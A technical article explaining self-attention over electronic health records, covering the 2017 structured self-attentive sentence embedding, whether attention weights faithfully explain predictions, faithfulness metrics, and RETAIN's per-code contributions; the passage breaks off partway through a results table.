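# Self-attention over patient records: finding the relevant events and reading attention weights as explanations

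## Patient records as sequences, and what it takes for a weight to explain a prediction

An electronic health record is the file in which a hospital, clinic or insurer keeps a patient's diagnoses, prescriptions, procedures and test results, each with a date. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have trained neural networks on these records to predict what will happen to a patient next. Many of these networks use self-attention, a mechanism that assigns each entry in the record an attention weight between 0 and 1. The network then bases its prediction on a summary of the record in which entries with larger weights count for more.

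The attention weights over one record sum to 1, so they look like shares of credit, and developers often show them to doctors as the reason for a prediction. *Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Barbosa, Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) lists attention visualisation among the widely used explanation methods in medicine and names misleading interpretations as a risk of such methods in general. Whether the weights explain a prediction depends on what the records contain and on what the network does with them before computing the weights.

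### What a record looks like to a model

The basic unit of a patient record is the event, a single entry such as a diagnosis, prescription, procedure or test result. All the events from one contact with the health system make up a visit. Most events have a medical code, a standard identifier from a system such as the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). Here is an invented history of a 67-year-old woman.

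| Visit | Events | What someone who knew the case could add |
|---|---|---|
| 12 March 2019, clinic | E11.9 (type 2 diabetes); I10 (high blood pressure); metformin; long-term blood sugar 7.9% | The diabetes is several years old |
| 3 April 2019, eye clinic | E11.9; H25.9 (cataract) | Same diabetes, entered again |
| 9 June 2021, clinic | E11.9; I10; Z12.31 (breast cancer screening); mammogram | Nobody suspected cancer; the code justifies the bill for the scan |
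| 21 June 2021, clinic | I25.10 (coronary artery disease); exercise stress test | A suspicion only; the test was normal and the code stayed |
| 2–8 November 2022, hospital | I50.9 (heart failure); E11.9; furosemide; potassium 3.1 mmol/L, sample at 23:40; echocardiogram | A nurse drew blood late at night because the patient was short of breath |

The model receives the dates, codes and values, but not the words in brackets, which are for the reader, or anything in the last column. The record contains seventeen events, four of them the same diabetes code, and a gap of more than two years in which the woman may have been healthy or may have gone to another hospital.

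*The Taxonomies, Training, and Applications of Event Stream Modelling* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) represents each event as a triple of time, type and value, and treats events with the same timestamp as an unordered set. A network that reads events one at a time still needs an order, so the software assigns an arbitrary one. Zhu and colleagues warn that this can lead the model to infer a dependency between events that merely happened at the same time.

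Real records run much longer than seventeen events. In *Context Clues*, Wornow, Bedi and colleagues (2024) counted 1,364 events for the average patient at one academic medical centre, only 237 of them distinct. Part of the repetition comes from copying forward, where staff enter the same chronic diagnosis at visit after visit, often for billing. Events are also unevenly spaced. For most patients, the standard deviation of the time between consecutive events was between 115 days and 3.2 years. In one of the largest current studies, *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025) trained models on 115 billion events from 118 million patients.

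Billing affects what goes into a patient's record in ways that a model cannot detect. Denny (2012), in *Mining Electronic Health Records in the Genomics Era*, explains that American insurers pay for a procedure only if it comes with an allowable diagnosis or symptom. For example, they will pay for a brain scan for a headache but not for chest pain. Clinicians also bill a code for coronary disease when they only suspect it. Records can also omit events that happened. In one comparison that Denny reports, procedure codes identified only 106 of 174 completed colonoscopies, mostly because another hospital had done the missing ones. Among laboratory values, missing ones frequently outnumber observed ones, according to *Characterizing and Managing Missing Structured Data in Electronic Health Records*.

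The staff's judgement also shapes the record. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic services and found that those in a severe health class had about five times as many days with laboratory results as the healthiest. Hospitals collect most blood samples in the early morning, in time for the ward round, so a sample at another hour suggests that somebody was worried. The review *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* points out that the time at which a clinician orders a test predicts death, in some cases better than the result does. An event can therefore be highly informative for non-medical reasons, and *Medical world models* (2026) draws the general lesson that a model of such events has to separate changes in the patient from artefacts of how the hospital observes the patient.

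### Why most events do not matter for a given question

Typical tasks are to predict whether a patient will die in hospital, be readmitted within 30 days of discharge, or receive a particular new diagnosis within a year. Wornow and colleagues used fourteen tasks, including predicting readmission, a long stay, abnormal laboratory results, and first diagnoses of hypertension, lupus and pancreatic cancer.

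Suppose we want to predict, on 8 November 2022, whether the woman in the table will be back in hospital within 30 days. Her heart failure is relevant, and the furosemide (a drug that drains excess fluid) and low potassium probably are too. The cataract and the mammogram almost certainly are not. If we instead want to predict whether she will develop diabetic eye disease, the blood sugar from 2019 becomes one of the most useful entries and the echocardiogram is no longer relevant. An event's relevance depends on the outcome being predicted, so we can't filter the record once and use the result for every prediction.

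Only a few entries in a patient's record are useful for a prediction, and some of them are old, so discarding old entries can make predictions worse. The best model in Wornow and colleagues' comparison could take in about 16,000 entries and reached an average AUROC of 0.807, where AUROC is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The previous best, limited to 512 entries, had 0.777. The two models also differed in design, so the longer history doesn't explain the whole gap, but versions of the same design that could take in more entries also tended to do better, with one exception.

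Most studies of attention on patient records use MIMIC, a family of public, de-identified hospital datasets from Boston, but studies that use MIMIC can give their models different data. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) extracts first-hand measurements from 48-hour intensive-care episodes, 28,626 from MIMIC-III and 46,140 from the newer MIMIC-IV, with a death rate of about 14% in both. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses ICD codes and laboratory events from MIMIC-IV, with 137,778 patients for predicting death and separate sets for length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes.

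### From events to weights

A network cannot calculate with a code such as "E11.9", so it first looks the code up in an embedding table, which gives each code a vector of perhaps a hundred numbers. Training adjusts these numbers until codes with similar consequences have similar vectors.

The next part of the model, the encoder, turns each event's vector into a new one, usually using the events around it. A recurrent encoder reads the sequence one event at a time and keeps a running memory. At each position it combines the memory with the new event to produce a vector called the hidden state. Many models run a second pass from the end backwards and join the two results, so the hidden state at "heart failure" contains some information about the diabetes before it and the potassium test after it.

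A small learned function gives every hidden state a score, and softmax turns the scores into weights. It raises the number e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to 1. Two events with scores of 1 and 0 get weights of about 0.73 and 0.27. Attention pooling is the weighted sum of the hidden states:

c = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + aₙhₙ

Here hᵢ is the hidden state at position i, aᵢ is its attention weight, and c is a single vector that stands for the whole record, however long. A last layer turns c into a probability. (Some models compute several sets of weights over the same sequence, called hops.)

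This mechanism is called self-attention because the scores come from the sequence itself. The same name also covers pairwise self-attention, which is used in the transformer, the design behind current language models. In pairwise self-attention, every position computes weights over every other position. *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence* (Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps. Each item yields a query, a key and a value. The similarity between one item's query and another's key sets the weight, and the output at each position is a weighted sum of the values.

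Attention pooling over a record of 1,364 events produces 1,364 weights, one per event. Pairwise self-attention over the same record produces about 1.86 million, and a transformer produces a new set in each layer. To show a doctor one number per event, someone has to reduce these weights by averaging them, picking one layer, or weighting them with gradients as Fan and colleagues did. The choice can change which event ranks highest.

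### The claim, and two ways for an explanation to be good

The claim under test is that a large weight on an event means the event drove the prediction. Rizzo and colleagues treat the weights as evidence, because they are facts about a calculation. They treat the claim as an interpretation of that evidence, which needs testing like any other hypothesis, and they consider it already disproved. Fan and colleagues take a milder view for hospital records, concluding that attention can explain predictions faithfully "when leveraged properly".

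An attention weight could fail to explain a prediction for several reasons. The weight applies to a hidden state, which is a mixture of inputs. In *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) suspected that this mixing is why attention weights do not in general give faithful explanations. The last layer may also make little use of a hidden state that has a large weight. And since weights are never negative, they cannot show whether an event raised or lowered the risk.

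Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which people tend to confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, whether or not it is faithful.

Suppose the model puts the readmission risk of the woman in the table at 41%, and the screen highlights "heart failure" with a weight of 0.6 (the numbers are invented). Her doctor accepts this because heart failure patients do often return to hospital. Deleting the heart failure code, however, lowers the risk only to 40%. Restoring the code and changing the hour of the potassium sample, but not its value, from 23:40 to the routine early morning lowers the risk to 18%. The model had relied on the late hour, which reflected a nurse's worry. The encoder had carried that signal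 into the hidden state at the neighbouring heart failure code, where the model placed the attention weight. The highlight was plausible but unfaithful, and the doctor had no means of noticing. On a ward that takes all its samples in the evening, the score would be wrong and the screen would still highlight "heart failure".

Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending together with an explanation. They say a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation.

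DeYoung and colleagues ranked the words of film reviews by attention weight and by LIME, a method that fits a simple model to predictions on many altered copies of an input. The attention ranking agreed better with the passages that people had marked as evidence (0.417 on a scale where 1 is perfect, against 0.280 for LIME and 0.259 for a random ranking). But removing the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the model's output by 0.187 on average, against 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for random words. So attention matched people's judgment better than LIME did, but by this measure it was less faithful to the model, though still well above chance.

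### Yardsticks for faithfulness

Nobody can directly observe why a model makes a prediction. Researchers use proxies that rest on different assumptions and can disagree, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out. Several of these proxies produce an attribution, a score for how much each input mattered to the prediction, which researchers can compare with the attention weights.

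The gradient is the oldest of the common measures of an input's importance in deep learning. *Explainable Deep Learning in Healthcare* (Jin, Sergeeva and colleagues, 2021) defines the basic version as the size of the derivative of the output with respect to an input, which is how fast the prediction would change if that input changed very slightly. This makes sense for a blood value, but a diagnosis code is either in the record or not, so a very slight change to its vector doesn't correspond to any possible patient.

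A more direct method is to delete one event, run the model again and note how the prediction changes. This works poorly when the record repeats information. Deleting one of the woman's four diabetes codes leaves the other three, so the prediction may hardly change even if diabetes was decisive.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency work with groups of events. Let m(x) be the model's probability for the outcome it predicted from record x, and let r be the events that an explanation ranks highest. DeYoung and colleagues define

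comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

If the model gives 0.80 on the full record, 0.30 without the top events and 0.75 with only those events, comprehensiveness is 0.50 and sufficiency is 0.05. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, because the model needed the inputs it found, and low sufficiency, because those inputs were nearly enough by themselves. Both scores depend on how many events count as "top", so DeYoung and colleagues average over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% and compare with a random ranking.

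All removal tests feed the model histories unlike any it was trained on, such as a patient on furosemide with no diagnosis, or a lifetime with only three entries. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that the model's output on such an input depends partly on accidents like its random starting values, because its training included nothing like it. The score then measures something other than what the model learned to rely on. They propose including cut-down inputs in training, which lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across six text datasets. This doesn't help with a model already in use, because it requires training the model differently.

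Replacing an event is less disruptive than deleting it. Yeo and colleagues tried deleting the event, replacing it with the median value from the training data, and replacing it with the same patient's nearest observed value of the same variable. They prefer the last as the most realistic. It suits potassium, which hospitals measure repeatedly, better than a diagnosis that appears once. The result depends on which treatment is used, and *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) lists this dependence as a tradeoff for the method's simplicity.

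The scores can also be manipulated. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023), a procedure designed to game the measure raised the comprehensiveness of attention from 0.13 to 0.61 on a set of clinical-trial articles without changing the model's predictive performance. The scores are safest to use for comparing explanations of the same model, with events removed in the same way.

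The remaining test uses artificial records. The experimenter decides which event determines the outcome, then checks whether the large weights fall on it. This is the only test here with a known correct answer, but artificial records lack most of the copying, gaps and billing entries of real ones. A model may also reach the right prediction through another event that tends to accompany the one the experimenter chose.

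## The structured self-attentive sentence embedding of 2017

The attention pooling that developers later applied to patient records began as a method for sentences. In *A Structured Self-Attentive Sentence Embedding*, Lin, Feng and colleagues (2017) wanted to turn a sentence of any length into an embedding, a fixed number of values from which a network could predict, for example, a restaurant review's star rating.

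Most networks of the time reduced a sentence's hidden states to a single vector by keeping only the last one, averaging them all, or using max pooling, which takes the largest value of each coordinate across all positions. Attention already existed, but it usually needed something outside the sentence, such as a question, to determine which words were relevant, and some texts, such as restaurant reviews, come with no question. Lin and colleagues replaced the question with parameters learned in training, so the trained network computes the attention weights from the sentence alone.

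### From hidden states to the embedding

Their encoder is a bidirectional LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network with learned gates that control what stays in its running memory. The forward and backward passes each produce u numbers per position, so a hidden state has 2u numbers, and the hidden states of n words form a matrix H with n rows and 2u columns. In the experiments u was 300, so each word had a hidden state of 600 numbers. (For a patient record, read "event" for "word" throughout.)

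A single set of weights comes from

a = softmax(w₂ tanh(W₁Hᵀ))

W₁ is a learned matrix that turns each hidden state into a shorter list of numbers, 350 of them in the Age and Yelp experiments described below. The function tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. The vector w₂ holds learned factors that multiply these numbers, and the sum of the products is the position's score for the softmax. The score depends only on the hidden state at that position. Training adjusts W₁, w₂, the encoder and the final classifier together to reduce prediction errors, without labels for which words should get large attention weights.

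Lin and colleagues found that one set of weights usually settles on one component of a sentence, such as a group of related words. A long sentence may have several components, for example two clauses joined by "and". They therefore used r sets of weights, or hops, by replacing the vector w₂ with a matrix W₂ that has one row per hop:

A = softmax(W₂ tanh(W₁Hᵀ))

M = AH

Each row of A holds one hop's weights over the n positions, and the corresponding row of M is the sum of the hidden states weighted by them. With 30 hops and 600-dimensional hidden states, M holds 18,000 numbers regardless of sentence length.

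The gain from extra hops levelled off early. When Lin and colleagues varied r from 1 to 30, the model with one hop did about as well as competing methods that use a single vector, several hops did clearly better, and anything between 10 and 30 gave similar results. Extra hops have shown a similar benefit in probes, small classifiers that read the internal states of a larger model and now use the same design. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) defines such a probe with several hops (current papers call them heads) for Google's Gemini models. EleutherAI's *attention probes* tested the design on two small language models, where a probe with one head gave mixed results against plain averaging and one with eight heads mostly beat it. The weights also spread over more positions as the number of heads grew, which made the more accurate probes' weights harder to read.

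### The penalty for redundant hops

These equations allow all 30 hops to learn the same weights. An, Lyu and colleagues (2020), in *Repulsive Attention*, retrained the model without any safeguard against this. In a four-star review that praised the food but complained about the atmosphere and service, almost every hop had its weight on the word "amazing".

To prevent this, Lin and colleagues add a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

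P = ‖AAᵀ − I‖²

The double bars stand for the Frobenius norm, whose square is the sum of the squares of all the entries in a matrix. AAᵀ has a row and a column for each hop. The entry for two different hops is the sum of the products of their weights at each position. It is near 0 if the hops favour different positions and near 1 if both put almost all their weight on the same one. Each diagonal entry is the sum of one hop's squared weights. The penalty pushes AAᵀ towards the identity matrix I, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

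The woman in the earlier table has five events in her hospital stay: heart failure, diabetes, furosemide, low potassium and an echocardiogram. Suppose each of two hops gives one event a score of 3 and the other four a score of 0. Since e³ is about 20.1 and e⁰ is 1, the event with the higher score gets a weight of 20.1/24.1, or about 0.834, and each of the others gets about 0.042. Each diagonal entry of AAᵀ is then 0.834² + 4 × 0.042², or about 0.70.

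If one hop puts most of its weight on heart failure and the other on potassium, the entry that compares them is about 0.07. The penalty is 2 × (0.70 − 1)² + 2 × 0.07², or about 0.19. If both put most of their weight on heart failure, that entry rises to 0.70 and the penalty to about 1.16. The table adds two cases in which the hops spread their weight.

| Weights of the two hops | Diagonal entries | Entry comparing the hops | Penalty |
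|---|---|---|---|
| 0.834 on heart failure; 0.834 on potassium | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Half each on heart failure and furosemide; half each on potassium and diabetes | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.834 on heart failure in both hops | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.16 |
| 0.2 on every event in both hops | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.36 |

The hops in the second row share no events, yet their penalty is more than twice that of the first row because of the diagonal entries. A hop that spreads its weight evenly over k events has a diagonal entry of 1/k, and the penalty pushes that entry towards 1, which a hop can reach only by putting all its weight on one event. Lin and colleagues intended this, because they wanted each hop to focus on as few words as possible.

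A few strong phrases often determine a review's rating, but medical risk can build up over many entries. If a patient's chance of readmission comes from ten events that each add a little, a hop that weights all ten evenly has a diagonal entry of 0.1 and a penalty of 0.81, close to the maximum of 1 for a single hop. The total penalty is zero only when each of the 30 hops puts all its weight on a different event, and 30 events are a small fraction of the average record. A record with fewer events than hops can't reach zero penalty, since some hops must share an event. Training balances the penalty against prediction accuracy, using a coefficient to set the penalty's strength (1 for Age and Yelp, 0.3 for SNLI).

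The more obvious measure of the difference between two hops is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for weights aₖ and bₖ is the sum of aₖ log(aₖ/bₖ) over all positions. Lin and colleagues considered it the best measure of diversity but found training with it unstable. They suspected this was because they were maximising many KL divergences at once, instead of minimising one as is usual, and so driving many weights to nearly zero.

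The five events show why that is likely. When the two hops each give a score of 3 to a different event, the divergence between them is about 2.4. Doubling the scores to 6 raises the favoured weights only from 0.83 to 0.99, but it raises the divergence to 5.9, which keeps rising without limit as the small weights shrink. The Frobenius penalty drops from 0.19 to less than 0.001 and can fall little further. Lin and colleagues also preferred their penalty because KL divergence favours hops that differ but not hops that are concentrated, and because their penalty needed only a third of the computation.

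For patient records, a penalty that keeps hops distinct without forcing each to focus on one event would fit better. Chen, Ling and Zhu (2018), in *Enhancing Sentence Embedding with Generalized Pooling*, tried several penalties on a related model whose weights are vectors instead of single numbers. One penalizes hops whose parameters differ by less than a threshold, but does not directly constrain the weights. It gave the best results on three of their four datasets and raised accuracy on Yelp reviews from 65.25% to 66.55%. None of the four datasets was medical.

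### The experiments

Lin and colleagues tested the model on three tasks. On the Age dataset, the model predicts which of five age ranges a tweet's author belongs to. They trained it on 68,485 tweets and tested it on 4,000. On the Yelp dataset, the model predicts a review's star rating, from one to five. They used 500,000 reviews for training and 2,000 for testing. The third task uses the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which has 570,000 pairs of sentences. For each pair, the model predicts whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither.

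On Age and Yelp, "A Structured Self-attentive Sentence Embedding" mainly compares attention with max pooling over the same kind of encoder. Attention reached 80.45% against 77.40% on Age, and 64.21% against 61.99% on Yelp. On SNLI, the paper compares its model only with published models that also encode the two sentences separately. Its model reached 84.4%, just behind the best of these at 84.6% and a point ahead of the next.

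They also trained the model without the penalty. Accuracy fell to 79.27% on Age and 61.74% on Yelp but hardly changed on SNLI. On Yelp, the model with 30 hops and no penalty did slightly worse than max pooling, so attention beat max pooling only when the penalty was used.

Later work makes these gains look less secure. An and colleagues averaged results over ten training runs with different random starting values, both with and without the penalty. Chen and colleagues trained their own max-pooling model on Age and Yelp splits of the same size.

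| Model | Age | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, max pooling | 77.40% | 61.99% | not tested |
| Lin and colleagues, attention without penalty | 79.27% | 61.74% | about the same as with it |
| Lin and colleagues, attention with penalty | 80.45% | 64.21% | 84.4% |
| An and colleagues, attention without penalty | 81.47% | 69.3% | 83.79% |
| An and colleagues, attention with penalty | 81.30% | 70.2% | 84.55% |
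| Chen and colleagues, max pooling | 82.30% | 65.00% | 85.3% |

In the repeated runs, the penalty raised accuracy by 0.9 points on Yelp and 0.8 on SNLI, and lowered it slightly on Age. Chen and colleagues' max pooling beat the 2017 attention model on all three datasets. Their encoder also had better word vectors and extra information about spelling, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pooling, but it does mean that changes unrelated to attention can change accuracy as much as attention did. Chance also matters, because with 2,000 test reviews an accuracy near 64% has a standard error of about 1.1 points, half the original gain on Yelp.

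The size of the classifier also complicates the result on Age. The layer that takes the 18,000 numbers in M as input had 72 million parameters in the Age model. When Lin and colleagues cut most of its connections, leaving 0.8 million parameters, accuracy dropped to 77.32%, about the same as with max pooling. A similar cut on Yelp lowered accuracy by only 0.35 points.

### Two heat maps, and interpretation as a side effect

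In medicine, the design's appeal lies more in the matrix A than in its accuracy. Lin and colleagues describe interpretation as a "side effect" of the method, because the model computes the weights anyway and anyone can print them over the text. They draw a separate heat map for each hop from its row of A. They also add up all the rows and rescale the total to sum to 1, which gives a single map of what the whole embedding draws on. In the example above, where the two hops focus on different events, the weights in the combined map are about 0.44 each for heart failure and potassium and 0.04 for each of the other three events.

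Doctors would probably prefer the combined map, which has one number per event, but it weights all hops equally. The classifier can weight them differently because it has separate parameters for each row of M. If the parameters for the heart failure hop were close to zero, the map would still show 0.44 on heart failure.

For Yelp, Lin and colleagues drew combined maps for five one-star and five five-star reviews, picked at random from those on which the model was confident. The large weights mostly fell on phrases that express a strong opinion. In longer reviews the model missed some of these phrases; in one, it put much of the weight on "so much fun" and little on "highly recommend". For Age they showed one tweet, in which adding the penalty moved the weight from "it", which they considered not very relevant to the author's age, to "mail-replies spam".

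Both examples test plausibility and not faithfulness. Lin and colleagues didn't remove the highlighted words to see whether the prediction changed.

They did not discuss how the model could put its weight on "it" in this tweet and still reach 79.27% on the whole test set, well above max pooling. If the model often put its weight on words like that, it can't have got its information from those words alone. One tweet proves little, but a simple explanation is that the hidden state at "it" contained information from the rest of the tweet.

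### What a hidden state contains

Lin and colleagues correctly describe an attention weight as the contribution of the hidden state at a position. They then say that the combined map shows which words the embedding takes into account and which it skips. This follows only if the hidden state at each word is mainly about that word. They expected roughly this, arguing that each hidden state needs to supply only short-range context around its word because attention can reach every position directly. But training doesn't enforce this, because it rewards correct predictions regardless of which hidden states hold the information.

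A simplified calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose each hidden state is a weighted mixture of the original events, and let mᵢⱼ be the share of event j in the hidden state at position i. (In a real LSTM the mixing isn't a simple sum.) The share of event j in the final summary is then

a₁m₁ⱼ + a₂m₂ⱼ + … + aₙmₙⱼ

and not aⱼ. Take the hop with 0.834 on heart failure. Let the hidden state there be 30% heart failure, 50% potassium and 20% the other three events, and let the other four hidden states contain only their own events. Heart failure then supplies 0.834 × 0.3, or about 25% of the summary. Potassium supplies 0.834 × 0.5 + 0.042, or about 46%. The heat map would still show 0.83 for heart failure and 0.04 for potassium.

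Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, demonstrated the mixing in a bidirectional LSTM with attention and a simple linear classifier. In such a model, one can calculate the prediction with all the attention weight on a single position. In one example from a set of film reviews, most positions, including those of neutral words, gave nearly the same probability as the full model. If hidden states mainly represented their own words, only a few positions would give a confident prediction. On a news dataset, the probability from a single position averaged 0.89. They call this mixing lateral information leakage.

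How far the information travels seems to depend on training. *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns* (2021) describes an artificial task in which one keyword determines the answer. Early in training, the hidden states near the keyword were the most informative. After long training with equal weights on every position, the hidden state at the end of the sequence was the most informative, regardless of where the keyword was.

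Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) measured this mixing in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* by calculating how widely the influence on each hidden state spreads over the input words, from 0 if one word determines the state to 1 if all words matter equally. Bidirectional LSTMs scored 0.71 on long film reviews and 0.93 on short ones. Transformers also mix information across words. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) studied BERT, a transformer language model from 2018, and found that after the first layer a word typically accounted for only 30.6% of the vector at its own position, and for less in later layers. They also found that most of the mixing came from nearby words and that a position's own word usually remained the largest single contributor, partly supporting the 2017 expectation. More recent work assumes that mixing occurs. *What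 LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), which applies attention pooling to a language model, notes that each internal state already contains information from earlier words, and according to *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), even the state at a full stop can hold a summary of the sentence before it.

*Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues, 2020) measured how closely an LSTM's hidden states align by averaging the cosine between each hidden state and their mean. For hospital notes from MIMIC, the average was 0.61 in a diabetes task and 0.46 in an anaemia task, compared with 0.02 for vectors in random directions. If hidden states were nearly identical, any set of weights would produce nearly the same summary, so the weights would mean little. On several of the paper's datasets, randomly shuffling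 the weights left the predictions almost unchanged.

The redundancy penalty doesn't solve either problem, because it is computed from the attention weights alone, without the hidden states. Two hops can weight different events and still extract nearly the same content. An and colleagues measured the average distance between the vectors that different hops produce. On the Age dataset, the penalty raised this distance only from 0.129 to 0.178, while their own method raised it to 0.49.

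Concentrating the weights on fewer positions may make them worse explanations. When Meister and colleagues did this by replacing softmax with a function that can output exact zeros, the hidden states remained about as mixed as before. The more they concentrated the weights, the less the weights agreed with gradient measures of which words mattered. They did not test the 2017 penalty, which concentrates weights differently. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports a more favourable result for transformers, in which sparser attention made it much simpler to trace how a model reached an answer. But that method follows information through the layers of the network and does not treat a weight as a measure of how much a word contributed.

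A more direct remedy is to change the hidden states. Mohankumar and colleagues penalised similarity between them, which lowered the diabetes figure from 0.61 to 0.08 and accuracy by 0.3 points. This makes the hidden states different from one another but doesn't guarantee that each is about its own word. Tutek and Šnajder penalised the distance between each hidden state and the vector of the word at that position. The average single-position probability on the news dataset fell from 0.89 to 0.62, and the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms, fell by about one point. They recommend such a step to anyone who wants to read the weights as an explanation, but warn that it is not foolproof.

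The claim would remain unproven even for a model with no mixing. Pathologists' software often uses the same pooling formula on scanned tissue slides, as *GCE-MIL* (2026) describes. An encoder processes each small patch of the slide separately, so its vector contains nothing from other patches, and the software presents the patches with the largest weights as the evidence. *GCE-MIL* objects that training optimises those weights for classification, not for their quality as evidence. The review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) also warns that a patch with a high weight need not have caused the prediction, and that differences in staining or between scanners can influence the weights.

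## RETAIN: computing what each medical code adds to a prediction

A model can avoid mixing information between positions by encoding each part of its input separately, as the pathology software does with patches of a slide. But order matters in patient records, and encoding each part separately loses it. *RETAIN* (Choi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2016), short for "reverse time attention", encodes every visit separately and uses the rest of the history only to compute weights. This design yields a formula for how much each medical code raises or lowers the predicted risk. In a 2021 survey, Jin and colleagues called RETAIN the best known model of its kind.

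### The five steps

RETAIN gives weights to visits, not to single events. The first step turns visit j into a vector. The input xⱼ is a list with one place for every possible code, holding 1 if the visit has that code and 0 if it doesn't. The visit's vector is

vⱼ = Exⱼ

where the learned matrix E has one column per code. Because xⱼ contains only ones and zeros, vⱼ is simply the sum of the columns for the codes in that visit.

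In the second step, a recurrent network processes these vectors from the most recent visit back to the oldest. A learned function turns the network's hidden state at each visit into a number, and softmax converts these numbers into one attention weight αⱼ per visit.

In the third step, a second recurrent network reads the same vectors in the same order. For each visit, it produces a list βⱼ with one number for every coordinate of vⱼ. The tanh function keeps these numbers between −1 and 1, so they can shrink a coordinate and also reverse its sign.

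The fourth step combines everything into one vector for the patient:

c = α₁(β₁ ⊙ v₁) + α₂(β₂ ⊙ v₂) + … + αₙ(βₙ ⊙ vₙ)

The sign ⊙ means multiplying two lists coordinate by coordinate. The fifth step multiplies c by a list of output weights w and adds a constant b to give a risk score s = w·c + b. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), converts the score into a probability. (For several outcomes at once, the model uses softmax instead.)

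Choi and colleagues call β "variable-level attention", but βⱼ contains one number for each coordinate of the embedding (128 in the heart failure model described below), not one for each code. All the codes in one visit share the same βⱼ and differ only in their columns of E.

### Why the recurrence sits in the weights

In the usual design, a recurrent encoder produces the vectors and a small function produces the weights. RETAIN swaps these roles because Choi and colleagues wanted to avoid mixing information from different visits, as a recurrent encoder's hidden states do. Each visit's vector therefore represents only that visit's codes. The drawback is that the order of visits, and any interaction between codes in different visits, can affect the prediction only through α and β.

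Choi and colleagues had both networks read the visits in reverse order, partly to imitate doctors, who in their account start with the present and work back. They also wanted each new visit to be able to change the scores of all the earlier ones. A network that reads forwards has seen only the first visit when it computes that visit's score, so later visits could not change it.

The order in which RETAIN reads a record may not matter much. De Bois, El Yacoubi and Ammi (2020), in *Enhancing the Interpretability of Deep Models in Heathcare Through Attention*, adapted RETAIN to predict the blood glucose of people with diabetes 30 minutes ahead. They saw no benefit from reading backwards and concluded that it is not essential to the design.

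### From a weight to a contribution

Every step after the weights is a multiplication or a sum, so the risk score splits into one term per code. Write uₖ for the column of E that belongs to code k. Replacing vⱼ in the formula for c with the sum of its columns gives

s = b + the sum of ωⱼₖ over all visits j and codes k

ωⱼₖ = αⱼ × [w · (βⱼ ⊙ uₖ)] × xⱼₖ

The quantity ωⱼₖ is the contribution of code k in visit j. For a code that is present, xⱼₖ is 1, so multiplying by it doesn't change the contribution. For a measurement such as potassium, xⱼₖ is the value itself. Since s is the log-odds of the outcome, a contribution of 0.36 multiplies the odds by about 1.43.

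An example with a single coordinate, an output weight of 1 and b = 0 shows how much a contribution can differ from an attention weight.

| Visit | α | β | Value of v | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.9 | 2.0 | +0.36 |
| B | 0.8 | −0.1 | 1.0 | −0.08 |

Visit A moves the score 4.5 times as far as visit B, and in the opposite direction, but a heat map of α would make B look four times as important as A. The weight α therefore gives neither the size nor the direction of a visit's effect. Choi and colleagues warn that α alone can't explain why a visit mattered, but they still recommend using the largest α to find the visits that contributed most, which in this example would select B instead of A.

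One code in a visit can also raise the prediction while another lowers it. If the 2.0 for visit A is the sum of 3.0 from one code and −1.0 from another, the first contributes +0.54 and the second −0.18.

Averaging signed contributions over many patients can hide a code's influence. A code that adds 0.36 for half the patients and subtracts 0.36 for the rest averages zero and looks irrelevant. De Bois and colleagues therefore drop the signs and rescale the contributions before averaging.

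### The heart failure study

Choi and colleagues used records of 14.4 million visits by 263,683 patients at Sutter Health, an American health system. The average patient had 54 visits with about three codes each. The researchers used existing grouping schemes to reduce about 174,000 possible codes, most of them for drugs, to 615 groups.

The main experiment used only part of this data to predict a first diagnosis of heart failure from the preceding 18 months of records. It included 3,884 patients who received the diagnosis and 28,903 similar patients who did not. Choi and colleagues trained the model on 75% of these patients, tuned its settings on 10% and tested it on the remaining 15%, or roughly 4,900 patients.

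| Model | What it receives or does | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Counts of each code, without order | 0.790 |
| Network with one hidden layer | The same counts | 0.826 |
| Recurrent network, two layers | Visits in order, no attention | 0.871 |
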